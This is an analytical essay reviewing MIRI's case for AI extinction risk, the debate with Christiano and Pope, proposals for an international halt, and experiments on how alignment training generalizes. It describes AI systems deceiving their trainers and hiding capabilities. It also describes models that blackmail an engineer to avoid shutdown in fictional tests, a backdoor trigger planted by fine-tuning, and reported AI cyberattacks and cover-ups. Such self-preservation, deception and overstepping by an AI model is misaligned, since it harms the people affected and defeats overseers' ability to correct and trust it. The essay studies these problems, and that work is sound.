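Christiano also disputed what would come before the first critical try. He expected earlier AIs either to transform scientific research or to kill people in more boring ways before any AI could build nanotechnology and overpower humanity. He doubted stories in which an AI hides how capable it is, because developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things and that training would select against an AI that held back. He expected AIs to improve themselves gradually, mostly by doing the same kind of research people do.

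The point about impressive work makes it harder to believe that an AI could go from looking mediocre to building nanotechnology with no visible steps in between. It doesn't rule out an AI that hides its intentions and does everything its trainers reward while waiting for a chance to take over.

Yudkowsky had already debated takeoff with Christiano in an exchange that MIRI published in November 2021. He thought regulation and slow-moving industries could keep early AI from affecting economic growth much, so the warning Christiano wanted to see in the output figures might never come. Bensinger and colleagues add that within a year, AI went from never beating a professional Go player to never losing to one. The Go example doesn't answer Christiano directly, because he also doubted that AI would pause at the human level. His claim was about how many useful, slightly weaker systems would exist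 just before a decisive one.

Bensinger and colleagues' better reply is that people may waste the warnings they get. The first AIs that try to deceive their evaluators will be bad at it, so some observers will conclude that the behaviour is harmless. Even after a clear warning, a careless project may carry on when a cautious one stops. Meanwhile, the economy increasingly depends on AI, so shutting it down gets more expensive. All of this is plausible, and it brings MIRI closer to Christiano's view that the institutional side is harder.

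Christiano called the idea of a pivotal act misguided. Like Karnofsky a year later, he thought aligned AIs could reduce the danger in many modest ways, none of which had to be decisive. They could do alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up opportunities that a rogue AI would otherwise have exploited to grow. He also pointed out that a laboratory able to destroy everyone's chips could impose whatever government it liked, and that existing states would rightly see it as a mortal threat.

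Yudkowsky answers in his list that none of these modest uses prevents somebody else from building a dangerous AI a year later. Bensinger and colleagues also call it unsound to plan on aligning a superintelligence with the help of unaligned AIs, because developers couldn't trust those AIs with work as complex as alignment research. Christiano expected AIs to become useful for such work well before they became catastrophically dangerous.

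A hypothetical example illustrates the dispute about pivotal acts. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a rogue AI causes a catastrophe, and modest measures cut it to 1%. Over ten years, the total risk falls from 65% to about 10%. But if the risk stays at 1% a year, it adds up to about 39% over fifty years. Christiano is therefore right that no one act has to end the danger for people to be much safer, but Yudkowsky is also right that the protection has to keep improving or the danger has to end at some point.

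Christiano also criticized Yudkowsky for preferring to gamble on a laboratory using a barely controllable AI to restrict the world's computers, when people could try to get the same restriction through ordinary politics. This criticism looks more important now than it did then. Christiano agreed that such a success would be historically unusual. But he thought its probability was much higher than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chance of survival, and that anybody who dismissed it needed to be extremely confident about how governments behave.

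### The TIME article and the 2024 strategy

Yudkowsky first made a prominent case for the political route in March 2023. An open letter had just called for laboratories to take a six-month pause from training AIs more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. He responded in TIME magazine with "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its abilities at the time, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long.

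Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Countries would track every GPU sold and shut down the large computer clusters that train the most powerful AIs. They would cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wanted other countries to be willing to destroy the cluster from the air. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

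Some critics objected that this went well beyond enforcing a treaty, because it would threaten countries that had never signed one. Defenders compared it to the ban on biological weapons and noted that countries had bombed foreign facilities before without starting a war. But those precedents did not involve attacks on nuclear-armed states, the case that matters most here.

How reasonable the proposal looks also depends on how likely one thinks AI is to cause a catastrophe. Somebody who expects near-certain extinction can accept a substantial risk of war to avoid it. One critic who put the risk from AI below 20% called the plan insane. The judgment also depends on how much the threat would raise the risk of war and how much it would reduce the danger from AI.

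In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained the organisation's change of mind in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI had adopted three objectives during 2023: policy, communications and research. Its main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and the communications work was mostly meant to support that goal. Bourgon expected policy and communications to take priority over research from then on.

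Until recently MIRI had put much more hope in some solution that used an aligned AI, because the difficulties of a worldwide halt had seemed so obvious. Bourgon said MIRI reversed its view because it had become less hopeful that anybody would find a technical solution in time and more hopeful that talking to the public and policymakers could work.

The second reason was based on events in 2023. Yudkowsky's article was TIME's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking everyone for their probability of doom. At the start of the year, MIRI would not have predicted that much interest.

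This is good evidence that people had begun to listen, but much weaker evidence that governments would give up a profitable and militarily useful technology. Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse. If governments weren't ready to halt, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field later.

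His colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed, and MIRI printed her dissent in a footnote. She supported a short push for regulation but thought MIRI had more to offer in research over a longer period. She wanted it to hire more empirical researchers and work out how regulators could measure safety. She thought technical arguments for government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at laboratories were needed more than philosophical arguments for the public. She didn't expect much regulatory success within one to three years.

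Another reader warned that if alignment seemed to make progress, whether real or fake, MIRI could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings about AI. A commenter writing from MIRI's side replied that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they didn't believe alignment research would come too late. Many people could support a halt for other reasons, but MIRI's own case still depends heavily on its 2022 judgment that alignment efforts were failing.

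### What MIRI now asks for

Yudkowsky and Soares presented the case to a general audience in September 2025, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that building a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding would lead to human extinction, whoever built it. Their argument still centers on the first critical try, and they describe a gap between the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after. They compare alignment to launching space probes, running nuclear reactors and securing computers. Engineers can test a probe only on Earth before it has to work in space, and they usually can't bring it back for repairs.

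Bensinger and colleagues also demand a worldwide ban. They think rules in the United States and a few allied countries would be useless if others carried on, and that humanity would probably not survive waiting for a clearer danger. As a first step, they want governments to create an off switch by finding out who is developing advanced AI, tracking the hardware, confining the work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agreeing in advance on who could order a shutdown. They hope people who oppose a full ban might still support this, because it would also help with smaller accidents.

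Bourgon drew a similar distinction when speaking to Canadian members of parliament. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he said that building an off switch means being able to impose strict limits on the most powerful general systems if governments decide to, not shutting down all AI development. He also said that the political will for this didn't yet exist.

MIRI's governance researchers have compared the halt with other possible futures. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a lightly regulated world much like the present, a national AI project run by the United States, and a world where countries sabotage each other's projects to slow them down. It finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all three, and recommends building an off switch that would probably lead to a long halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats that conclusion.

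The most detailed version of the halt comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition and run its executive council. The draft sets limits on training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs:

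| Total computation in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |

Some existing models already exceed the top limit. According to Scher and colleagues, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much computation. People could keep using current AI for permitted purposes, but nobody could train a new model on that scale.

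The coalition would find and monitor AI chips. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than that of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their rated speed in a common 16-bit training format, they would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about two weeks to reach 10²². So the chip limit would make a banned run very slow to carry out in secret, but it wouldn't be enough on its own to catch every run that needed approval.

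Better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit, because developers could get more ability out of the same computation. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can look for data centres that use a lot of electricity, but developing a new algorithm may take only a few people and a modest number of chips.

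Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, though progress in AI could make it less effective later. They accept that it would mean giving up benefits from AI, end the United States' lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian control. They also write that the political will is missing, which fits Thiergart's doubt that regulation would succeed quickly.

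*Comments on MIRI's The Problem*, a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, strongly supports building the off switch and preparing for a halt in case one proves important. But it calls a halt "expensive and risky" and mainly favors strategies that don't need one. This is close to Christiano's position on pivotal acts, which also leaves room for several less drastic measures to work together.

### Whether this contradicts the 2022 argument

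Yudkowsky opened item 4 by writing that people can't just "decide not to build AGI", which seems to contradict MIRI's present strategy. But he made an exception in the same item, writing that restraint by powerful actors would only postpone the deadline unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

Scher and colleagues use very similar reasoning. They estimate that a halt by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that the halt has to cover every country. Their draft falls a little short of what item 4 demanded, because it tracks new chips rather than ending their production, and it doesn't ban all software research.

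MIRI's turn to seeking a halt conflicts more clearly with the reasoning behind the pivotal act. Yudkowsky had argued that people couldn't stop other developers without a powerful AI, because those developers would resist and were just as capable. He had also expected every known pivotal act to remain politically unacceptable. MIRI now hopes that governments, including those of the countries where the leading developers are based, might be persuaded to stop them. An enforced halt would serve the same purpose as a pivotal act without using an AI, and nothing in the technical argument about alignment implies that this is impossible.

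MIRI mainly changed its judgment about politics, and not by much. It went from thinking a halt was hopeless to thinking it was very unlikely but better than the alternatives, partly because the alternatives had come to look worse. The new strategy is therefore consistent with most of the 2022 argument and in some ways follows from it, since preventing people from building a superintelligence is the obvious thing left to try if nobody can align one in time.

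Still, Yudkowsky had been too confident when he ruled out coordination in the September 2021 chat. Christiano warned him in June 2022 that he couldn't justify so much confidence in this political judgment. Less than a year later, public reactions surprised MIRI enough that it reorganised its work on the assumption that the judgment was wrong, or at least less certain. The halt hasn't happened, so Yudkowsky may yet be right about the outcome.

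A halt would also solve only half of the problem in items 3 and 4. It would remove the time limit for as long as governments maintained the halt, but whoever eventually built a superintelligence would still have to get it right on the first critical try. Bensinger and colleagues think preparing for that could take several generations of researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares don't want people to attempt it at all with their present abilities. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, they would use the time to make humans smarter, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people.

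## Why training was not expected to produce aligned goals

A halt would give people more time before the first critical try, but they would still need a way to give an AI the goals they want. At present, training is the only general method. In items 10 to 22 of the June list, Yudkowsky argued that training would produce an AI that behaves well while people can correct it and then pursues other goals.

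### Training has to happen where failure is harmless

Distribution shift is a difference between the limited range of situations a network learns from (its training distribution) and the situations it meets later. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network that learns to recognise forks. A new fork of a similar design, seen from a familiar angle, is a small shift. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table, is a large one. The post classes training a chatbot and hoping that it will run the world well as a large shift too.

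Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its average loss, a measure of how bad its outputs are, over the training examples. Two sets of parameters that give identical outputs on every training example have the same average loss, however differently they make the network behave elsewhere. The network's behavior in a new situation therefore depends on which kind of parameters the training procedure tends to find. Most of the dispute between Yudkowsky and his critics is about that tendency.

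Yudkowsky first argued that because alignment has to work on the first critical try, developers can't train on the cases that matter most. They have to train an AI in settings where a misaligned system is harmless and hope that its good behaviour holds in settings where a misaligned system is deadly.

Yudkowsky thought a pivotal act would require abilities far beyond those an AI could practise safely. Developers could not train an AI through a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, or through a thousand attempts at burning all GPUs, which other people would notice. The AI's abilities would therefore have to generalise well beyond its training, and its alignment would have to generalise as far.

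Greater intelligence is itself a distribution shift, because a smarter AI has options that a weaker one never had. Yudkowsky expected many problems to stay hidden until AIs became smarter. One example was an AI that deceives its programmers by acting more aligned than it is. If we know nothing about the order in which problems appear, we might guess that this one is in the middle. About half of the problems of superintelligence would then first appear after AIs had begun to deceive their programmers, whether or not anybody had noticed.

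Researchers can try to provoke the later problems early, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky accepted that this would help if they foresaw all the dangerous problems, reproduced them in the right form, and found solutions that still worked on the real problems, but he doubted they would. An AI that knows it could really kill its operators faces a choice that no weaker AI has faced. He expected training against a staged version of that choice to leave "local patches" that a superintelligence's thinking would break. He also thought abilities might grow so fast that many of these failures would appear at once.

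All of this shows that there is a gap between training and use, but not that alignment will fail to carry over from one to the other. Yudkowsky expected abilities to carry over easily, so he needed a reason to think that goals would do worse.

### Getting from a score to a goal

Researchers divide the alignment problem into outer alignment, where the training signal rewards the right goal, and inner alignment, where the trained system adopts that goal. In item 16 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky argued that training on even a perfect signal does not by itself make that signal the system's goal.

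*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) demonstrated this on a small scale with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

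If the coin is worth 10 points and is always at the right-hand end in training, an agent that goes for the coin earns the same score as one that goes for the right-hand end. Each gets 10 points on every level it completes, so the score favours neither. If the coin is somewhere else in 2% of the training levels and the second agent always misses it there, that agent's average falls to 9.8, a small but consistent difference that training can act on. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in even a small percentage of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

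CoinRun is a clear example of inner misalignment, because the agent was rewarded for getting the coin but learned something else. It also fits the claim that abilities carry over better than goals, since the agent kept its skill at running and jumping. But the problem was easy to fix by moving the coin during training, and any developer who thought of the problem would do so. Yudkowsky's answer has to be that developers can't use a similar fix in the case that matters, because they would need to train the AI in some situations where it really could take over the world.

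In item 17, Yudkowsky made the broader point that nobody had a general way to put a chosen property inside a system or to verify that it was there. Training acts on a system's outputs, and an AI that is deliberately fooling its trainers can give the same outputs as one that means well. Researchers have since made some progress in reading a model's goals from its internals.

Recent evidence suggests that developers have only rough control over what a model picks up. Language models usually learn to be assistants partly by imitating sample answers, which are often written by another model, called the teacher. Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that deleting the samples that display a bad habit is often a surprisingly poor way to remove it. They studied a version of Google's Gemini that was sometimes confused about the date and that resorted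 to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both habits, while dropping the prompts did not. The researchers couldn't tell which features of the remaining data carried the habits. This supports item 17, though changing the teacher did work, so developers have some control even where they don't understand the mechanism.

Items 18 to 20 are mostly about outer alignment. When people score an AI's actions, the AI can earn a high score by doing what they want, by deceiving them, or by taking over the machinery that records the scores. More generally, training rewards what shows up in the AI's inputs, and very different states of the world can produce the same inputs. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* gives the example of a cleaning robot that aims to see no mess and can succeed by closing its eye. Yudkowsky granted that an AI might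 come to care about the outside world by accident, as humans partly did, but he knew of no way to direct that concern at a particular thing.

Human raters also make mistakes, many of them predictable. If raters score answers out of 10 and unconsciously add two points for a confident tone, an honest "I'm not sure" worth 5 gets 5, and a confident fabrication worth 4 gets 6. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this bias. If each rating also has a random error with a standard deviation of 2, averaging a hundred independent ratings shrinks that error to 0.2, but the two-point bonus remains. A system that learns the ratings perfectly will therefore learn to fabricate confidently. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI that fully maximised the raters' scores would kill them.

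That conclusion holds only if the AI is extremely powerful and pursues the scores single-mindedly. In today's AIs, the same flaw produces flattery and bluffing, which developers can often notice and correct. Yudkowsky's argument applies once the AI's mistakes are too subtle, or its tricks too good, for raters to notice.

### Why abilities were expected to carry over and goals were not

The central claim, in item 21 of Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", is that training corrects an AI's false beliefs more reliably than its wrong goals. A false belief makes the AI's predictions fail, so reality "hits back", as Yudkowsky put it, and training corrects the belief. A wrong goal doesn't cause this kind of failure. An AI that wants people to flourish and an AI that wants paperclips both need to know how much weight a steel bridge can hold. If either gets it wrong and the bridge collapses,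 that is evidence against its belief about the bridge, but not against its goal. As long as an AI with the wrong goal does what the trainers reward, training doesn't push it towards the right one.

In item 22, Yudkowsky added that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which training can find and which works almost everywhere, but that alignment has no comparable core. Together, these claims led him to conclude that "capabilities generalize further than alignment", at least once capabilities start to generalize widely.

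His main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection resembles a training process that scores organisms on inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of its genes an organism gets into later generations, including those it passes on by helping relatives. The score is simple, and selection applied it strictly for a very long time, but it didn't produce people who want to maximise their genetic fitness. People enjoy sex and good food and love their children because such feelings usually led their ancestors to have more descendants.

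Then people became able to reshape their surroundings. They learned how genes and reproduction work and used that knowledge to make contraceptives. They also flew to the Moon, though selection had never favoured anyone for skill at rocket engineering. Their abilities extended far beyond anything selection had tested, while their behaviour stopped tracking genetic fitness. Yudkowsky emphasised that this happened late. By his reckoning, farming began some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human takeoff and didn't immediately break the link between behaviour and fitness, which lasted until a burst of technology near the end.

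Soares made the same claim in summer 2022. He used the term "sharp left turn" for the point at which an AI starts to work well far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but its alignment fails to carry over. He didn't think this required an AI to rewrite its own code, since humans surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

In Soares's story, a fictional team called OpenMind trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI pursues objectives the team describes in English, lets certain characters remove it from the game, and answers moral questions correctly. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities grow rapidly. It keeps its habit of reasoning accurately, because accurate reasoning is useful everywhere, but loses its willingness to be shut down, because staying switched on helps with almost any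 goal.

Soares compared good reasoning to a well that a mind slides into, because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think, much as different sums teach the same arithmetic. But a mind that reasons well could have any goal, and he saw no similar well that draws an AI towards the goals its makers prefer. In a follow-up post, he added that the "sharp left turn", when an AI's capabilities suddenly generalize much further, would probably break alignment that had worked until then.

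He used one of Yudkowsky's tasks to show what developers would need to achieve. The AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry that exactly would take enormous ability. If the AI did this rather than some other impressive thing, its developers would have shown that they could direct it, and if it then stopped, that they could limit it.

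Soares acknowledged that he was summarising his position on the sharp left turn more than arguing for it. His point about beliefs and goals is sound as far as it goes, because evidence alone can't tell an agent what to want. But developers also influence goals by rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour, and how well that influence generalises is an open question. On that question, MIRI's case depended heavily on an analogy with evolution.

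### Whether AI training resembles evolution

The best-known criticism of the analogy is by Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argued that humans' sudden rise had a specific cause that AI training lacks. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only changes in its genes accumulate. Once people could pass knowledge on through culture, some of their learning began to accumulate too. Pope assumed that a brain makes two updates a second, or more than a billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. Even if only one part in ten thousand of that learning survived each generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

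AI developers have no such reserve to release. They spend most of their computation on training one large network, rather than running billions of learning steps inside each step of a larger process and then deleting the result. Pope thought it would be absurdly wasteful to do anything else. He compared evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who used landmines as hubcaps, and argued that other manufacturers would learn nothing about their own cars from the explosions.

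Pope also rejected the comparison between people using contraception and a trained AI meeting new situations. He argued that each person learns from birth, using the rewards built into the brain, so a modern person and a prehistoric one are like two networks trained on different data rather than one trained network in two environments. The difference in their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how an AI will act after training. He thought learning within a human lifetime was a better guide to AI than evolution.

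Pope's explanation of the sudden rise is broadly convincing, though some animals pass on learned behaviour, so the change can't have been as sharp as he describes. He didn't rule out a fast takeoff, since AIs might speed up AI research or seek out their own training data. But he expected either process to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to experiment on in advance.

His argument about goals is less complete. Even before contraception, hardly anyone wanted to maximise genetic fitness, so the failure in item 16 didn't begin when the environment changed. A better explanation is that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could favour only simpler desires that went along with it. A language model, by contrast, has read a vast amount about honesty and kindness before anyone starts training it to be honest or kind. This seems the most important difference between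 human evolution and language model training, and it supports the optimists' view.

Yudkowsky had tried to answer this kind of objection in item 15. He expected some readers to say that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers, passes along more information than natural selection does. He replied that they were ignoring the only known case in which an outer process had produced general intelligence. But a single case with a known and unusual mechanism is weak evidence of what usually happens, though it does refute the idea that strict training on a goal always instils that goal.

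Pope went further and said that evolution shouldn't be cited at all in forecasts of AI progress, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, which didn't come from MIRI, objects that the same standard would rule out most arguments from historical precedent. That objection is fair, because a precedent can deserve less weight when its causes differ and still deserve some.

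Later in 2023, Pope and the interpretability researcher Nora Belrose published *AI Is Easy to Control*. They pointed out that developers can inspect and change every number in a network, which nobody can do with a human brain, and that gradient descent uses this access to adjust the whole network towards the desired behaviour. Evolution could only alter genes, which build a brain indirectly. They also argued that human values can't be very complicated, since nearly everyone picks them up, and that language models learn them readily from text. They therefore expected a model to understand morality well before it became dangerous, so developers could train it to act on that understanding while it was still weak.

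MIRI's side replied that understanding values is different from holding them. Soares wrote in advance that he wouldn't find good answers to moral questions reassuring. He observed that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but argued that this doesn't make an enhanced chimpanzee more likely to give up its hunger drive once it understands genetic fitness. Rob Bensinger argued that a system can predict people without resembling them, just as a weather model doesn't have to be a cloud.

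This is correct, but it doesn't fully answer Belrose and Pope's argument. Their argument is about which goals training is likely to find, and a concept the network already has should be easier to find than one it lacks. Moral knowledge makes a good outcome easier to reach, but it doesn't guarantee one, because an AI that understands human morality also understands many other things it could pursue, including its trainers' approval.

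Some people reverse MIRI's claim and expect alignment to generalise further than capabilities, partly because it's often easier to judge whether a result is good than to produce it. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review that sets out both cases and ends up mostly pessimistic, traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AIs. Soares's story is more plausible if a system learns by itself for long periods than if people keep checking and correcting it, which makes its goals less likely to drift.

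### Experiments on how training spreads

Since 2022, researchers have been able to test much of this on language models, which are more like the AI systems MIRI was worried about than early humans are.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and in some of these it said that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

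The harm seems to have come from what the examples implied about the assistant. When users in the examples instead asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write equally bad code but didn't give hostile answers on other subjects. The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when a particular phrase was present. That model often gave misaligned answers with the phrase but almost never without it, so someone who tested it without knowing the phrase would have thought it safe.

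This supports item 17, because the training changed the model in a way that few people would have predicted from the data. The hidden phrase also shows that a model can behave well until its circumstances change, though the researchers put the phrase there on purpose. But the main result counts against the idea that training on behaviour yields only local patches, because a narrow lesson changed how the model behaved in general. Good character might also spread from a few thousand examples, as bad character did here.

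*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to that at Anthropic. Claude 4 models sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas. For example, a model working as a company's email assistant would learn that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair, and it would blackmail him. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and averaged the results of three such tests, for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. They measured text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

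| Extra training | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

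The advice was very different from the tests, because in the training conversations a person had the dilemma and the AI only talked about it, while in the tests the AI had the dilemma and could act. But the advice worked as well as 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests, and it gave the best overall result on a broader set of automated checks for misbehaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, since the rate rose to 19% if the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

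In related experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the best mixture of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit also persisted through later training by reward, at least when that training was aimed at harmlessness.

These results count against a strong reading of the 2022 claim, in which alignment training never generalizes far beyond its examples. They suggest that a model can learn something general from reasons, roughly as Belrose and Pope would have expected of a system that already understood human morality.

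But Kutasov and colleagues also found support for Yudkowsky's warning, in item 12, that a problem might return after a first patch suppressed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail score alone was therefore a very misleading guide to its behavior in other situations.

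The original failure also fits his account. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, which was enough while people mainly used the models to chat, but not once the models began to use tools and act on their own. Pope had listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and he didn't expect catastrophic interference between any pair of them. Claude 4's failure wasn't catastrophic, and Anthropic repaired it, but the model's abilities had extended to new situations and its alignment didn't until somebody noticed the problem.

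The researchers tried many sets of training data and compared them partly by their scores on these same tests, so some of the winning set's advantage could be luck. Luck probably doesn't explain a fall from 22% to 1%, especially as the broader checks improved too, but these figures are the best result of a long search, and a developer shouldn't expect to match them on a first attempt.

This may be why another team at the same company sounded more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AIs had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. These remarks come from a summary of a team's priorities, so they are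 less detailed than a report of an experiment. But they describe what people usually found when they tried to work out what training had done to a model, more than four years after the June list.

Other work has found that fixes carry over to moderately different settings. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods for ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers could already measure all ten failures, whereas item 13 was about failures that nobody has seen yet.

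### Situations that nobody can train on

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) restates the leap in item 10 more precisely. He uses "dangerous input" to mean a situation in which an AI really could go rogue and succeed. He wants developers first to make sure that their AIs follow instructions on safe inputs, and then to find good reasons to believe that they will also do so on dangerous ones.

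None of the experiments above includes a dangerous input. GPT-4o couldn't have enslaved anybody, and the blackmail tests were fiction, which Kutasov and colleagues think the models treated partly as the opening of a dramatic story. They used Sonnet- and Haiku-class models, which are not Anthropic's largest, and they write that nobody has solved how to align a superintelligence. A better score on these tests therefore shows that a method generalises from one harmless situation to another. That is some evidence about whether it would generalise from harmless situations to dangerous ones, because a method that failed at the first would be unlikely to succeed at the second, but nobody knows how to predict the second from the first.

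In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. These views are consistent, so pointing to well-behaved chatbots won't change the mind of somebody who shares Yudkowsky's view of the leap.

Safety may require less than Yudkowsky assumed. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Carlsmith (2025) argued that an AI with alien motives could still be safe if it followed instructions on the inputs that matter. Developers then wouldn't have to instil human values perfectly, as long as the AI's strange goals never led it to rebel. Yudkowsky would answer that a powerful AI with alien motives has a reason to rebel as soon as it can win. Carlsmith's approach depends on the AI's willingness to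 follow instructions outweighing that reason, which is another fact about how the AI behaves on dangerous inputs.

Safe tests can get closer to dangerous ones as models improve, but only while people can still recognise bad behaviour. *Returning to ARC* observes that even optimists about monitoring AIs, or about training them without incentives for takeover, typically expect those methods to fail at some point after people lose that ability. Nobody knows when the methods will fail, and the post describes it as plausible that all of them will fail before AI is broadly superhuman.

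## Stalled work on the core problems

If developers can't rely on training to give an AI the right goals, they need either a better way to build one or an AI that lets people correct it afterwards. MIRI spent years looking for both. Yudkowsky and Soares knew the results of that search better than any other evidence, and those results strongly influenced their 2022 verdict, as did their low opinion of other researchers' work.

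### MIRI's own research

MIRI published its first research agenda, on agent foundations, in 2014. Standard theories of decision-making treat an agent as something outside the world it acts on, like a person playing a video game. A real AI is a small part of the world it acts on, has to reason about itself, and may contain parts that work against each other. MIRI wanted a mathematical theory of agents like that.

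The researchers didn't expect such a theory to tell anyone directly how to build a safe AI. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) describes the aim as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares, who wrote much of the update, used infinity as an example. At ten, he was confused about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. He was no longer confused by twenty because later mathematicians had worked out clear concepts he could learn.

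One of MIRI's best-known results is logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved theorems. Ordinary probability theory offers little help with this because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. MIRI also developed new theories of decision-making and studied how computer programs could cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other.

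Anybody can check these proofs, but it's much harder to tell whether they brought anyone closer to an aligned AI. MIRI admitted that outsiders would mostly have to judge its progress by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Anna Salamon, a board member, said that without the concept of deconfusion MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

The programme that began in 2017 involved much more software. Its most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent that was as broadly useful but transparent and easier to align from the start. The researchers also wanted to experiment with deeper alignment problems than anyone had implemented on a computer. In November 2018, Soares wrote that none of them expected the work to die out soon, and that some hoped it might eventually open up all the basic problems of alignment.

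MIRI kept most of its results from then on private. One reason was that a good theory of how to aim an AI might also help people build more powerful ones. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors, which makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, so publishing something like it would be safe. Probability theory, however, helped people invent machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which of the two its own ideas would resemble. Researchers had also noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and they thought more freely once they knew their work would stay private.

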